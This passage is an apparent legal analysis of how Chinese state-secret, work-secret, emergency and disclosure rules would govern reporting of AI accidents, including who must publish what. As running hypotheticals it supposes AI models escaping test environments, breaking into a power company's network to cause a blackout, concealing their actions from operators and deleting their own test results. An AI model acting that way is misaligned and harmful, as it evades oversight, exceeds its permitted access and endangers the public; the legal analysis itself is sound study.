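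Under the classification provisions, material produced during classified work cannot be derivatively classified unless it summarises, combines or elaborates on the secret content. A note that a cooling fan failed and the server shut down would normally stay unclassified, even if the server held classified files. A reader with access can test a claim of derivative classification by asking for the original secret and comparing the two texts.

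The fourth situation could weaken this limit. A ministry might instruct its contractor to treat every test result from the ministry's secret data as classified, including results that reveal none of the data. The regulations seem to permit such an instruction, and they outrank the classification provisions. But an instruction about using a secret should still have some connection to that secret. If the contractor's unrelated public model later fails, the instruction should not affect what the contractor may say about that failure.

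### Matters that no catalogue lists

New technology will sometimes fail in ways that the writers of a state secrets catalogue did not expect. For example, a catalogue might list the design of a military AI model but not the discovery that the model conceals its actions from its operators. Article 25 of the implementing regulations covers matters that meet the law's test for a state secret but appear in no catalogue.

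The organ or unit proposes a secrecy level, a term and permitted readers, and provisionally protects the information. Within 10 working days of the proposal, it must refer the matter to the secrecy administration. The national administration handles the case when the proposed level is top secret or the proposal comes from a central state organ. The provincial administration handles all other cases. The responsible administration then has 10 working days to decide, and a provincial administration must report its decision to the national one.

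If nobody misses a deadline, provisional secrecy lasts at most 20 working days, or about four weeks. The laboratory does not appear to need classification authority to start the process, since Article 25 refers to organs and units in general. It can therefore restrict an accident report on its own initiative while public interest is likely to be highest.

The regulations do not specify what happens if the laboratory never refers the matter or if the agency doesn't answer in time. In either case, the proposal does not become a classification, because a state secret requires an official determination. But no provision automatically ends the provisional protection, so few employees would want to risk publishing the report even after the ten-day deadline. Anyone who meets a claim of provisional secrecy should ask for the date of the proposal and proof of the referral.

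### Harmless records that become secret together

An investigation team can create a secrecy problem by gathering documents in one incident file, even if none of them is sensitive alone. One substation's maintenance log may be of no interest to anyone, but logs from 400 substations could show which few an attacker would need to disable to black out a province.

Article 36 of the law requires organs and units to protect data that become state secrets when combined or linked. It also requires the secrecy administration and other departments to set up measures against leaks that arise this way. Henan's measures, from 河南省人民政府, add controls such as encrypted storage, authorised access and strict limits on sharing.

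Under the classification provisions, if combined data match a catalogue entry, the organ or unit must protect them accordingly. If they do not match an entry but have reached "a certain precision or scale" and meet the tests in Articles 13 and 14, the organ or unit must protect them provisionally and ask the central body in charge of the field to decide. The provisions give no figures for precision or scale and no deadline for the decision. It is unclear whether the 10-day limits in Article 25 of the regulations also apply. There is a good argument that they should, because the regulations rank higher than the provisions and do not exclude data, but the provisions name a different decision-maker.

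The rule covers data *after* they are combined. On a natural reading, each record keeps its previous status even if the combined set is secret, so the laboratory could give one substation its own log while withholding the full set.

The texts do not address whether the rule on combined data covers AI models. A model trained on thousands of unclassified documents may be able to combine them to answer a question that no single document could. If its answers reveal something that would meet the tests in Articles 13 and 14, officials might treat the output, and perhaps the model itself, as combined data. An accident in which the model gives such answers to the public could then be a leak of state secrets. This reading is an inference that extends the rule well beyond a folder of records.

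### Which parts of an incident file could qualify

A report can contain both secret and ordinary facts, so the rules let the classifier mark the secret parts (*midian*), meaning key content that has the essential qualities of a state secret and can be clearly separated from the rest. The law allows this where conditions permit but doesn't require it. The classification provisions are firmer about classified research projects, construction and procurement, where secret parts should be marked if they can be identified, with an annex or note if marking the text itself is impractical. An official explanation in 蒙城县人民政府's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024) presents the marking rule as a way to make classification more precise.

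A document takes the highest level and the longest term of any secret part, so a 60-page report with two secret paragraphs is a secret document even if those paragraphs are marked. Marking the secret paragraphs still helps anyone preparing another version, because the marks show which paragraphs to remove. It also helps with derivative classification, because a later report that uses only the unmarked pages has a much better claim to be unclassified.

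The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are probably the strongest candidate for classification in a typical file. The science and technology provisions protect essential "parameters" (*canshu*), and Chinese engineers use the same word for weights. In 2015 the drafters were probably thinking of settings in industrial processes, but a valuable unpublished model seems to fit both the word and the concern about competitiveness. A laboratory could not make that argument about weights it has already released for public download, because public information may not be classified.

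Training data need closer inspection because classified documents remain classified when a laboratory puts them in a training set. A large collection of ordinary records might also be a state secret, even if no single record is. Data from a "sensitive field" could also be a key point under the 2015 provisions. Public web pages do not become secret merely because a state laboratory downloaded them. The choice of pages might reveal a valuable method, but in that case the method would be the secret.

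The cause of an accident often has parts that can be considered separately. If a model escaped its test environment because of a novel feature of a classified training method, an explanation could expose the method, but if an engineer left a password in a shared file, there may be nothing scientific to protect. Disclosing the password problem can still raise a security concern while the password still works, but a short classification period or a release condition would suit that concern better than ten years of secrecy. "The cause is classified" is therefore too broad a claim for most reports, and the laboratory should be able to identify the sentence whose disclosure would cause harm.

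Information about the harm is usually harder to classify as secret. The number of people who lost electricity reveals no technical know-how, and thousands of people may already know about the outage. But exact figures might expose a weakness in the grid if they show how little damage brought it down. A catalogue could also contain a ground for classification as loose as the "social stability" clause in the surveying catalogue, and officials might try to apply it to news of deaths or public panic. They would still have to find a table entry that covers the information or send it through the procedure for unlisted matters.

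The bare fact that something failed is usually the weakest candidate for a state secret. "A model under test gained access to an outside network on Tuesday" reveals neither weights nor methods. The case for secrecy is stronger if the project's existence or purpose is secret, since the same sentence about a system for finding submarines would reveal that the system exists. The laboratory might also argue that the admission would damage the country's reputation. The 2015 provisions include that ground, but it applies to scientific matters that bear on national security and interests, and a general wish to avoid bad news does not obviously qualify. A laboratory that cannot classify the fact as a state secret may still try to withhold it as a work secret, which requires only "some adverse effect".

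## Check the limits on classification against past practice

Officials cannot legally classify some information, even if a leak would do harm. Article 4 of the law, which NPC Observer reproduces, keeps the 2010 duty to publish whatever laws or administrative regulations require to be public. Article 5 of the implementing regulations bars organs and units from classifying matters that should lawfully be public. It also bars them from publishing information involving state secrets, so a laboratory can break the article by wrongly classifying an accident report or by wrongly publishing one.

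Neither article lists the matters that must be public. Anyone challenging a classification must therefore find another rule that requires publication or rely on one of the four prohibitions in the 2025 classification provisions.

### What nobody may classify

Article 29 of the classification provisions bars organs and units from classifying:

- matters that the public needs to know widely or take part in;
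- work secrets, commercial secrets and private personal matters;
- matters that are already lawfully public, or whose spread nobody can control;
- matters that laws, regulations or relevant state rules require to be public.

The provisions don't define what the public needs to know. The nearest guide is the State Council's *Government Information Disclosure Regulations*, revised in 2019, which use almost the same phrase for information that administrative organs must publish without waiting for a request. Their examples include emergency plans, warnings and responses, and the results of inspections of work safety, public health and product quality. Applying these examples to the provisions is an inference, but it makes a vague phrase more specific. If the model in the earlier example is still inside the power company's network, people who depend on electric medical equipment need to know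 that the supply may fail again.

A laboratory can't label commercial or work secrets as state secrets, but this rule doesn't make the information public. Some information could fit both categories. For example, an unpublished training method might be a company's commercial secret and also help China compete abroad. The provisions don't specify which label prevails, but officials would probably treat the method as a state secret if it met the full test for one.

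The bar on classifying public matters would cover the blackout, since a whole city saw it. An engineer's unauthorised post is not lawful publication, but if thousands of people have copied it, nobody can control who knows the contents. This argument against classification works best for information that nobody had classified before the post. Article 42 does not list a leak as a ground for lifting an existing classification, so a classified log stays classified until the responsible body declassifies it. That body could do so if it accepted that publication would do no further harm, which is one of the listed grounds.

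The provisions' bar on classifying matters that must be public is slightly wider than Article 4 of the law. Article 4 refers to laws and administrative regulations, and the provisions add "relevant state rules". A national emergency plan is neither a law nor an administrative regulation, but it might count as one of these rules.

### When an accident is also an emergency

The *Emergency Response Law*, revised in June 2024 and in force since 1 November that year, is the general rule on publication that best fits a serious accident. It applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious social harm and that need emergency measures. A model that cuts off half a city's electricity would very likely qualify, though one that deletes its own test results normally would not.

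The *National Overall Emergency Plan*, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2025, has no separate category for AI accidents and mentions AI safety only among the risks that officials should monitor. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and social security events. Accidents include failures of public facilities and equipment, as well as network security, data security and information security incidents. The power company break-in would therefore probably qualify as a network security incident.

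Article 7 of the revised Emergency Response Law requires the relevant governments and departments to promptly publish information about an emergency, along with their decisions and orders. This duty dates from the original 2007 law, according to the *June 2024* issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024). The revision added a duty to correct false or incomplete information that could disturb social stability.

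The duty falls on governments and their departments, which usually excludes laboratories. The article has no exception for state secrets, which helps the case for publication, but it also doesn't list what an announcement must contain. A city could announce the blackout and the repair schedule without mentioning the model, and argue that it had complied.

Under the emergency plan, local authorities first publish brief information, then their initial findings and the measures taken, and then updates. If a major event causes heavy casualties or has a large social impact, the provincial authorities or the lead central department must make the announcements. If an event needs a national response, either the national command body makes them or the Party's Central Propaganda Department does so with the lead department. The first press conference should generally take place within 24 hours. These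 rules favour early publication of basic facts and keep announcements under official control. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) stressed the control, describing tighter government surveillance of media reporting on emergencies.

The rules on warnings are more exact. When a foreseeable accident becomes more likely, the local government at county level or above must issue an alert. Article 64 requires the alert to give the type and level of danger, the start time, the area at risk and the precautions to take. If investigators think the model could reach a second power company, the people at risk have a much stronger claim to be told that than to be given the technical explanation.

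The cause of an incident is far less protected from secrecy. Article 92 requires the government leading the response to establish what happened and why, and to report to the government above it, but does not require it to tell the public. The emergency plan provides for publication after the most serious class of event, when a State Council team or an authorised department investigates, but only "according to relevant provisions", which could include secrecy rules.

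The penalties are also uneven. Article 95 provides for discipline if officials conceal an emergency from their superiors or publish false information about it, and doing so has consequences. It also covers failure to issue a warning when harm results. It does not specifically list failure to publish other facts, though a superior body can order officials to perform any duty they have neglected.

### What the disclosure regulations add

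The disclosure regulations apply to more failures because they do not require an emergency. They cover information that an administrative organ makes or obtains while carrying out its functions and keeps in recorded form. They state that openness is the norm, and applicants no longer have to show a special need for the information.

The regulations do not cover most laboratories. They bind administrative organs and any organisation that a law or regulation authorises to manage public affairs. Public bodies in fields such as education, health and electricity follow separate sector rules. A journalist could therefore ask the science ministry for its record of the break-in, but would usually have no right under these regulations to ask a private developer for its logs.

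The ministry has several grounds for refusing. Article 14 excludes lawfully classified state secrets and anything that other laws or administrative regulations forbid it to publish. It also excludes unclassified information if releasing it might endanger national security, public security, economic security or social stability. An official who cannot justify classifying the number of people hurt in a blackout might still argue that publishing it would cause unrest.

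A separate exception covers commercial secrets and private information, but the ministry can release them if withholding them would seriously affect the public interest. It may also withhold internal drafts, discussion records and enforcement files unless another rule requires their publication. If the ministry can separate the exempt part of a document, it must release the rest and give reasons for the omissions.

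The rules are circular, because organs may not classify what must be public, but the disclosure regulations exempt what organs have classified. The word "lawfully" partly resolves this, since a classification that breaches Article 29 should not count as lawful. An applicant has a better case if they can cite a specific duty, such as the duty to issue a warning, because the general principle of openness is weak support on its own.

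For the power company break-in, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| Information | Who must publish it | Room for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing danger to the supply | Local government at county level or above | Very little |
| The blackout and the official response | Governments and departments concerned | Little for basic facts, more for detail |
| Results of a government safety inspection | The organ that inspected | Exceptions in the disclosure regulations apply |
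| The cause | The inquiry, for the most serious events | Considerable |
| The laboratory's own logs | Nobody, under these two sets of rules | The other bars still apply |

### Why a duty to report does not prevent classification

Article 29 protects matters from classification only if a rule requires them to be public (*gongkai*). A rule that requires a laboratory to report (*baogao*) to an authority does not count. A laboratory could therefore have to report every detail of the break-in to a ministry and still lawfully classify some of them.

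The *Emergency Response Law* separates the duty to inform the public from the duty to report to the government. Article 7 requires governments to inform the public, while Article 78 requires an organisation that suffers an accident to report it to the county government. Under Article 83, governments may also require citizens and organisations to supply information needed for the response, but must keep what they collect strictly confidential. A duty to supply information under that article therefore does not seem to be a duty to publish it.

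Press coverage can blur the distinction between reporting to the authorities and informing the public. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) describes prompt disclosure and a ban on concealment in the same sentence. The ban, in Article 61, concerns reports to the authorities, so an official who reports fully to the provincial government but tells the press nothing has not broken it.

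One event can trigger both the duty to report and the duty to publish. If the blackout is serious enough for the power company to report as an emergency, the governments concerned must also publish something about it. The two accounts can differ in detail. For example, the company might report which login the model used, while the city announces only that a network intrusion has interrupted the supply.

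An unclassified report that a developer sends to a ministry can also reach the public indirectly. A laboratory's log becomes government information when a ministry obtains it in the course of its duties, and the ministry is then responsible for deciding whether to release it. If someone requests the log and its release would harm the laboratory's lawful interests, the ministry must ask for the laboratory's views. The laboratory has 15 working days to answer, and the ministry can cite the public interest to overrule an objection.

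The distinction still holds under that route, because a properly classified report remains exempt from disclosure. But the regulator's actions may still reveal something. Administrative organs must publish inspection results, and penalty decisions that they think have some social impact, subject to the same exceptions. If a ministry fined the laboratory for weak access controls, the penalty notice could disclose the failure even if the ministry never released the technical report.

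### Death tolls and polluted soil

No AI case has tested these limits, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The accounts of the two episodes below come mainly from news coverage, so anyone who wants to cite them in a dispute should first obtain the official notices.

Until 2005, China treated total death tolls from natural disasters as state secrets. That September, the secrecy administration and the civil affairs ministry announced they had ended this practice. The bodies that controlled the classification decided it was no longer needed, and no court or member of the public forced the change.

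The 2005 decision covered natural disasters. It did not automatically release some unpublished figures on epidemics and workplace accidents that older public health and labour catalogues reportedly also listed. This calls for caution in applying the decision to AI accidents, which would more naturally be grouped with industrial failures than with earthquakes. Still, a blanket rule that the number of people killed by a failed AI system is secret would be hard to defend today. Article 7 supports publishing the number if the deaths occurred in an emergency, and a catalogue cannot override a law.

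The national survey of soil pollution is a less encouraging precedent. In early 2013 a Beijing lawyer asked the environment ministry for the results, and the ministry refused, calling the data a state secret. In April 2014 the environment and land ministries published a summary showing that about 16 per cent of sampled sites exceeded the national limits. The summary did not include results for individual sites.

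By 2013 the disclosure regulations had been in force for almost five years, and the publication duty in the secrecy law for more than two. Neither prevented the refusal. But the survey concerned pollution that had built up over decades, which was not a sudden event under the emergency law. The lawyer therefore had to rely on general duties of openness, which already had an exception for state secrets. This makes the case better evidence of the weakness of those general duties than of how officials treat a specific duty to publish.

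Many AI failures would resemble soil pollution more than an earthquake. Suppose a ministry tests the diagnostic models used in hospitals and finds that one in six gives dangerous advice. There would be no explosion or blackout, and officials might fear public alarm and damage to a favoured industry. They could publish a national percentage and withhold the names of the models and hospitals, as the two ministries did with soil. Patients would learn that a problem exists but not whether it affects their own hospital.

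The patient would have a somewhat stronger legal argument now, because Article 42 of the classification provisions requires a body to declassify a secret before its term ends if the public at large needs to know it, or if current rules require its publication. A ministry might still reject that argument.

### Correction from inside

The body that classified the information has the first chance to correct a mistake. It must review its secrets every year and declassify those that no longer qualify. A secret may no longer qualify because the law or catalogue has changed, because the secret it was derived from has been declassified, or because the body finds that publication would do no harm. For example, the body should consider releasing a classified description of the flaw used in the break-in once every power company has fixed that flaw.

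Under Article 20 of the law, information that an organ or unit kept secret while handling a matter also counts as declassified once it is officially published, if the organ or unit decided that its work requires publication. A ministry that announces the cause of the accident therefore cannot sensibly keep treating the announced facts as secret.

Superior bodies and the department in charge of the field have the strongest power to correct a wrongful classification, because they can tell the body that made it to change it or change it themselves. When the secrecy administration discovers a mistake, it must notify the body that made it and may order that body to correct it. A complaint about a private laboratory would naturally go to the ministry in charge of its field.

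Article 26 of the implementing regulations lets another organ or unit object to a classification. The objector first goes to the body that classified the information. If that body does nothing, or its decision doesn't settle the dispute, the objector can go to the secrecy administration. The national and provincial agencies divide these cases as they do for unlisted matters, but here the objector can take a provincial decision to the national agency.

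This procedure favours secrecy while it lasts, because both sides must protect the information at the highest level either claims. If the laboratory calls its report highly secret and the power company thinks it is not secret, the power company must treat it as highly secret until somebody decides. Article 26 sets no deadline for that decision, although the procedure for matters that no catalogue lists does have one.

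The power company could use this procedure only if it is an organ or unit. Journalists, patients and injured workers have no right to object under it. An engineer who thinks the classification is wrong would have to persuade their employer to object, or informally raise the problem with a superior body or the secrecy administration.

Article 9 of the *Emergency Response Law* lets any person or organisation complain that officials have failed in their emergency duties. A resident could use it to argue that the city should have issued a warning. The authorities must investigate, tell the complainant the result in a suitable way and keep the complainant's identity confidential. But the article doesn't give the resident access to the classified file or require anyone to declassify it.

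Officials can face discipline for classifying too much, but they have more reason to fear classifying too little. Under Article 58 of the secrecy law, either mistake leads to discipline only if the consequences are serious. The classification provisions require correction and criticism in milder cases. If a leak occurs, however, Article 67 of the implementing regulations adds penalties for many failures, including failure to classify properly. Needless classification seldom causes a leak. Its harm, such as a second accident that a warning might have prevented, may appear much later and be hard to trace back to the decision to classify.

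### What a court might review

Under a judicial interpretation that took effect on 1 June 2025, an applicant whose request for information fails must seek administrative reconsideration, a review within the government, before they can sue. In court, the agency has to prove that it acted lawfully, according to the Supreme People's Court's *SPC issues judicial interpretation concerning adjudication of government information disclosure cases* (2025). The applicant has to provide evidence of having made the request. Courts can order disclosure in suitable cases.

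The court's summary discusses commercial secrets and privacy but not state secrets. Article 14 of the disclosure regulations exempts only "lawfully determined" state secrets, so an agency relying on this exemption must presumably at least show that a lawful classification exists. A judge could check whether the officer who classified the information had the authority to do so, whether the decision came before the disclosure request, and whether the classification had expired. These checks would not require the judge to assess the harm a leak would cause.

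Judges may be unwilling to go further. Under Article 25 of the secrecy law, the secrecy administration decides disputes between organs and units over whether something is secret, and a court might well defer to its opinion. Even if the agency being sued fails to prove a valid classification, it can still argue that disclosure might endanger social stability, an argument that doesn't require a secrecy mark.

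Challenging a classification decision directly looks less promising than challenging the refusal of a request, which directly affects the applicant. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law excludes from court review acts that have no legal effect outside the administration, as well as higher bodies' supervision of lower ones. It does not mention classification, but a laboratory's decision to classify a report, or a ministry's refusal to correct the classification, looks like the kind of internal act it excludes.

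Court action can also delay disclosure, even when no state secret is involved. The 2025 interpretation keeps a procedure that lets courts suspend the release of government information when a plaintiff claims that it would expose commercial secrets or private matters. If a ministry decided to publish a private developer's accident report, the developer could ask a court to stop it by claiming that the report would expose commercial secrets.

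### Whether the 2025 provisions narrow secrecy

The text gives good grounds for reading the provisions as narrowing classification. Article 4 requires classification to be minimal and precise, and the rules on catalogues, written records and delegated authority serve the same purpose. A laboratory head who classifies an entire accident file as secret to avoid embarrassment breaks several of these rules.

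The 2014 provisions, which the current ones replaced, already seem to have contained a very similar list of matters that nobody could classify. Enforcement is the larger problem, because the power to correct a classification belongs to the body that made it, its superiors and the secrecy administration. An outsider may be unable to see the relevant catalogue entry, cannot use the objection procedure, and can go to court only after a request for information is refused.

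The provisions are likely to work best against careless or self-protective classification by a junior body. If a city institute hides an accident from a ministry that wants the facts published, the ministry can overrule the institute without waiting for a lawsuit. The provisions offer much less protection when the ministry also wants the facts kept secret. In the soil case, the ministry that held the data refused to release them, and an AI ministry could likewise withhold information about a national project it favours.

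## Judge whether the information is a work secret

Facts about an accident may still be restricted even if they fail the test for a state secret. Article 64 of the law protects a second category, work secrets (*gongzuo mimi*), and information can fall into it without an authorised officer's decision or any harm to national security. A laboratory that cannot classify the number of people hurt in a blackout as a state secret may still tell its staff that the number is a work secret. Organs and units may not label a work secret as a state secret, so anyone told that information is secret should first ask which kind of secret it is.

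### What Article 64 covers

Article 64 requires organs and units to follow the rules for work secrets when protecting matters that they produce or obtain while performing their functions, that are not state secrets, and whose leak would cause some adverse effect. It leaves those rules to a separate document. NPC Observer shows the article beside the earlier versions.

"Organs and units" has the same meaning here as in the rest of the law, so a laboratory with no involvement in state secrets falls outside Article 64 even if a city government owns it. The laboratory can still rely on confidentiality clauses and commercial secrecy. The doubt about whether a contractor becomes a unit also applies to Article 64.

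The word for "functions" (*zhineng*) usually means the role an institution exists to perform. It fits a ministry's inspections and a public institute's research, but it is an odd word for a private company selling a chatbot. A sensible reading would limit a developer's work secrets to information about its work for the state, though the article doesn't state that limit.

A body can "obtain" a work secret as well as produce one, so a ministry that receives an accident report may have to protect it. The same report could be a work secret at the ministry and an ordinary business record at the private developer that wrote it. Article 64 does not give the ministry power to stop the developer from disclosing the report, although a contract might.

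The state secret test comes first because a work secret cannot also be a state secret. A laboratory can therefore fall back on Article 64 if the secrecy administration rejects its proposal to classify an unlisted matter, and can start treating the matter as a work secret the same day.

The last condition, "some adverse effect" (*yiding buli yingxiang*), sets a very low threshold, because the effect can be slight and Article 64 doesn't specify who or what must suffer it. In one respect the condition is stricter than the test for a state secret. Article 64 covers matters whose leak "would" have an effect, while Article 13 covers those whose leak "may" do damage. Someone challenging a claim could therefore ask the laboratory to name an effect it actually expects.

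### What the drafters took out

The October 2023 draft had a tighter clause. Article 61 of the draft text hosted by NPC Observer required organs and units to *designate* such matters as work secrets and to assign responsibility for managing them. It covered only matters whose leak would hinder the body's normal performance of its functions or adversely affect national security or the public interest.

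Designation would have made it easier to check a claim that information was a work secret, because a formal decision normally leaves a record with a date and a name. Under the final text, a laboratory can claim in June that a review written in March was a work secret all along, and it may have no record that proves or disproves this.

The harms named in the draft would have mattered most for embarrassing facts. If an accident review found that an institute's director had ignored two warnings, the institute would have had to argue that a leak would disrupt its work or hurt the public interest, and the public interest would arguably favour disclosure. Under the final wording, damage to the director's reputation might be enough. The draft was still broad, though, because almost any leak gives an institution extra work.

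The legislature had not released the revised text when the second reading began, so outsiders could comment only on the October wording. Dang, in *China's top legislators weigh changes to state secrets law*, had to rely on state media, which pointed to tighter rules over the "work secrets of government departments". Geotechnopolit regards the general language as a legislative technique that leaves room for later rules. This is plausible, but it also means that the limits on the work secrets category depend on those rules.

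### The measures that nobody has published

By December 2026, more than two and a half years after the law took effect, the authorities appear to have published no national measures on work secrets, though they may have issued some internally. The rules of Henan's provincial government, 河南省人民政府, require organs and units to protect work secrets according to "relevant national provisions" and refer to matters that meet "the conditions" for a work secret. These phrases suggest that national rules exist, but drafters also use such wording for documents not yet issued, and "the conditions" could be those in Article 64.

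A lawyer could argue that Article 64 has no effect without the measures, because it requires protection under them. This argument became much weaker on 1 September 2024, when the State Council's implementing regulations took effect. Article 73 of those regulations directly requires organs and units to manage their own work secrets and to protect them with technical safeguards and self-monitoring.

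Article 73 also requires each central state organ to set the specific scope of work secrets for its industry or field, based on its actual work, and then file a copy with the national secrecy administration for the record. The article does not require the administration's approval.

A ministry has much more freedom with its list of work secrets than with a classification catalogue. Article 73 does not require it to consult experts, show that the list is necessary and reasonable, or publish anything. The ministry could comply by writing the list in private and sending a copy to the secrecy administration.

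For an AI accident, the most relevant lists would come from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China). None of them appears to have published one. The break-in at the power company could concern research, networks and electricity, so several lists might apply at once, and Article 73 has no rule for overlaps.

It is also unclear whether a list is exhaustive. Article 73 uses the phrase "specific scope" (*juti fanwei*), which the law also uses for the catalogues of state secrets. This suggests that a matter missing from the list is not a work secret, particularly as the regulations have no procedure for unlisted work secrets. But Article 64 defines work secrets by the effect of a leak, does not mention lists, and outranks the regulations. A laboratory would probably rely on Article 64, and a journalist or an opposing lawyer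 would rely on the list, if they could get it.

The closest published rule for research is the "restricted" grade in the marking standard for scientific reports. But the standard doesn't use the term "work secret", so a "restricted" stamp doesn't prove that Article 64 applies.

### Henan's second life for old secrets

Henan's rules contain the clearest published provision on what happens when a state secret expires. Under Article 35, if a declassified matter meets the conditions for a work secret, the organ or unit must designate it as one. Nobody may then publish it without the consent of the body that originally classified it. If publication is necessary, the information must first go through a secrecy review.

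If a Henan institute classifies an accident report at the lowest level for ten years, the report stops being a state secret when the term ends. The institute can then conclude that releasing it would still have some adverse effect, which makes the report a work secret with no new term and no fixed date for another review. The institute can still block publication even though it can no longer classify the report.

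Converting a declassified matter into a work secret can make sense if officials declassified it because publication would no longer harm national security, since its release could still cause some smaller problem. But if they declassified it because the public needs to know it, immediately making it a work secret would defeat the purpose.

The national legislature dropped the designation step, but Article 35 of Henan's rules restores it for declassified matters. This shows that local drafters still found designation useful, although Henan's rules don't bind an institute in Beijing or Shanghai.

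### An old idea in offices and universities

The term "work secret" was in use long before 2024. The 2005 Civil Servant Law required civil servants to keep work secrets and separately banned disclosing them, according to passages translated by Geotechnopolit. The Anti-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, imposes a similar duty on national security staff. *保密法律法规知识复习点*, an undated study list on the website of Qinghai province's civil affairs department, includes a question for officials on how a work secret differs from a state secret. Its questions follow the 2010 version of the secrecy law.

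Universities applied the concept of work secrets to research and to people who were not civil servants. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's *广东技术师范学院保密工作管理规定* (2012) covers work secrets, also termed "internal matters", that arise in teaching, research and management, and prohibits staff from spreading them without approval. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics' *浙江财经大学保密管理暂行办法* (2014) covers documents and devices that carry state secrets or work secrets.

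Northwest A&F University's rules, posted on the website of the Academy's soil and water institute, define "internal matters" as anything that is not a state secret but is unsuitable for publication for a certain time. The definition does not require that publication would cause harm, so an AI researcher at a university with such rules might have had to keep quiet about a failed experiment well before Article 64 existed. That duty came from the employer and had no support in the secrecy law.

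### How the two kinds of secret differ

The table compares the published national rules. "None" means the law and the implementing regulations set no rule, though an unpublished measure or an employer's own rules might apply.

| Question | State secret | Work secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the list? | The national secrecy administration, alone or with a central organ; the Central Military Commission for military matters | Each central state organ for its own field |
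| Who decides on a particular matter? | A classification officer with authority, or a higher body | None |
| Does it need a mark? | Yes, with level and term | None |
| How long does it last? | Usually up to 10, 20 or 30 years | None |
| How often must the holder review it? | Every year | None |
| Who settles a dispute? | The secrecy administration | None |
| What happens after a leak? | Discipline, or criminal liability in grave cases | Discipline if the circumstances are serious |

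Because of these gaps, a laboratory that wants to protect a review properly has no published standard for marking or storing it. Someone who wants the review released has no expiry date to wait for and no officer whose authority they can check.

Marking is unreliable even for state secrets. CBL Translations' *China's Expansive State Secret Laws Explained* describes government agencies that label documents haphazardly or copy a document's text without the label. A contractor who receives an unmarked page about an accident may therefore not be able to tell whether it is a state secret, a work secret or neither. The safest course is to ask the sender in writing.

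Penalties for leaking a work secret are lighter and apply to fewer people than those for leaking a state secret. Article 73 of the regulations allows discipline only if someone breaks the relevant rules, a work secret leaks as a result and the circumstances are serious. The law penalises illegally copying or storing a state secret even if nothing leaks. If someone outside the disciplinary system leaks a state secret, the regulations also let the secrecy administration press the department that supervises that person to act. Article 73 has no such provision, so a private engineer who leaks a work secret seems to face no penalty under it, though the employer might dismiss the engineer. Sending the same document abroad is riskier because criminal liability can extend to some unclassified information.

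Several other duties apply only to state secrets. An organ or unit does not have to report a leaked work secret to the secrecy administration within 24 hours, and the secrecy law does not require a social media platform to remove a post that contains a work secret.

The sanctions also give a manager who wants to keep an accident quiet, but doubts that the report meets the state secret test, a reason to call it a work secret instead. Officials can face discipline for wrongly classifying an accident report, but the published national rules have no matching penalty for wrongly calling it a work secret.

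### A rule for officials or an open-ended category

Geotechnopolit makes the fullest case that Article 64 changes little. Besides its point about government staff, it argues that every state has information that is sensitive but not classified, such as the American category of "controlled unclassified information", which is limited to people who need it for their work. CBL Translations adds that a leaked work secret does much less damage than a leaked state secret, so the law protects work secrets less strictly.

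Other lawyers focus on the missing definition. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) describes work secrets as "not clearly defined", and the firm expects companies to adjust how they check documents before sending them out of China. The firm already advises caution because officials might retroactively designate information as a state secret. Officials may not need to designate information at all for it to be a work secret. CBL Translations reports the concern that future agency rules could widen the category.

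The American comparison supports the critics' case as much as Geotechnopolit's. The US National Archives publishes a register of the categories that agencies may use, so an outsider can at least check whether a category exists. China's central organs can write similar lists but have no duty to publish them. Geotechnopolit concedes that the new clause creates ambiguity and urges the authorities to define the boundaries clearly.

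The two readings lead to different results for an internal incident review. Suppose the laboratory whose model broke into the power company is a city-backed institute with one classified contract. Its safety team writes a 40-page review that uses nothing from the classified project. The review contains a list of unfixed flaws in the institute's network, notes of interviews with engineers, the finding that the director ignored two warnings, and the time the blackout began.

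The unfixed flaws are a work secret on either reading, because an attacker could use them. That reason no longer applies once the institute has fixed them. There is also a good case for treating the interview notes as a work secret while the inquiry is running, since witnesses who read each other's accounts might change their own. The case for keeping the time of the blackout secret is weak on either reading, because a whole city noticed it.

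The finding about the director is difficult to classify. If Article 64 only codifies the protection of official work, the institute should have to show that a leak would disrupt that work, as the draft required. If the article is taken literally, embarrassment is an adverse effect, and the institute can withhold the finding for as long as the embarrassment lasts. The final text fits the literal reading better because the drafters removed the specific harms listed in the draft. A court or ministry could still adopt the narrower reading, and the unpublished measures may require it.

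The readings also differ on who must keep the information secret. If the article covers only officials, an engineer who is not a civil servant could describe the review to a friend at another institute without breaching the article. But the engineer's institute must take protective measures, and the obvious one is to order all its staff not to disclose the information, as the university rules from 2012 and 2014 do.

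Article 64 does not bind every company and citizen. Although the 2024 text shortens the general duty in Article 5 from guarding state secrets to *baomi*, literally "keeping secrets", Article 3 defines *baomi* as guarding state secrets, so the duty does not extend to work secrets. When the legislature wanted a wider duty in the Anti-Espionage Law, it added work secrets explicitly. The 2014 version of that law required citizens and organisations to keep state secrets about counter-espionage work, and the 2023 revision added work secrets about it. If state security officers investigated the break-in as foreign espionage, the engineers they questioned could have a duty of silence under that law even if Article 64 did not apply to them.

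### Can an agency refuse a request for a work secret?

The disclosure regulations have no express exemption for work secrets. If a journalist asked the science ministry for its copy of the review, the ministry's simplest ground for refusing would be the exemption for anything that another law or administrative regulation forbids it to publish. It could cite Article 64 or the ban on civil servants disclosing work secrets.

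As the laws are written, calling a document a work secret should not be enough to refuse a request. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law requires "necessary" protection but does not forbid publication. The ban in the Civil Servant Law is aimed at officials who leak, not at a ministry that decides to release a document. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law also favours release, because it requires publication of matters that laws or administrative regulations say must be public, and the disclosure regulations are administrative regulations.

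The ministry may not need to call the information a work secret, because the exemptions for internal records and social stability could cover much of an unfinished review. An applicant should ask the ministry which exemption it relies on. For instance, a final list of safety failures is harder to describe as a discussion record than the minutes of the meeting that produced it.

The work-secret label also doesn't affect the local government's duty to warn people if the model could enter a second power company, but the warning can leave out the interviews and the director's mistakes.

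### Telling a superior body

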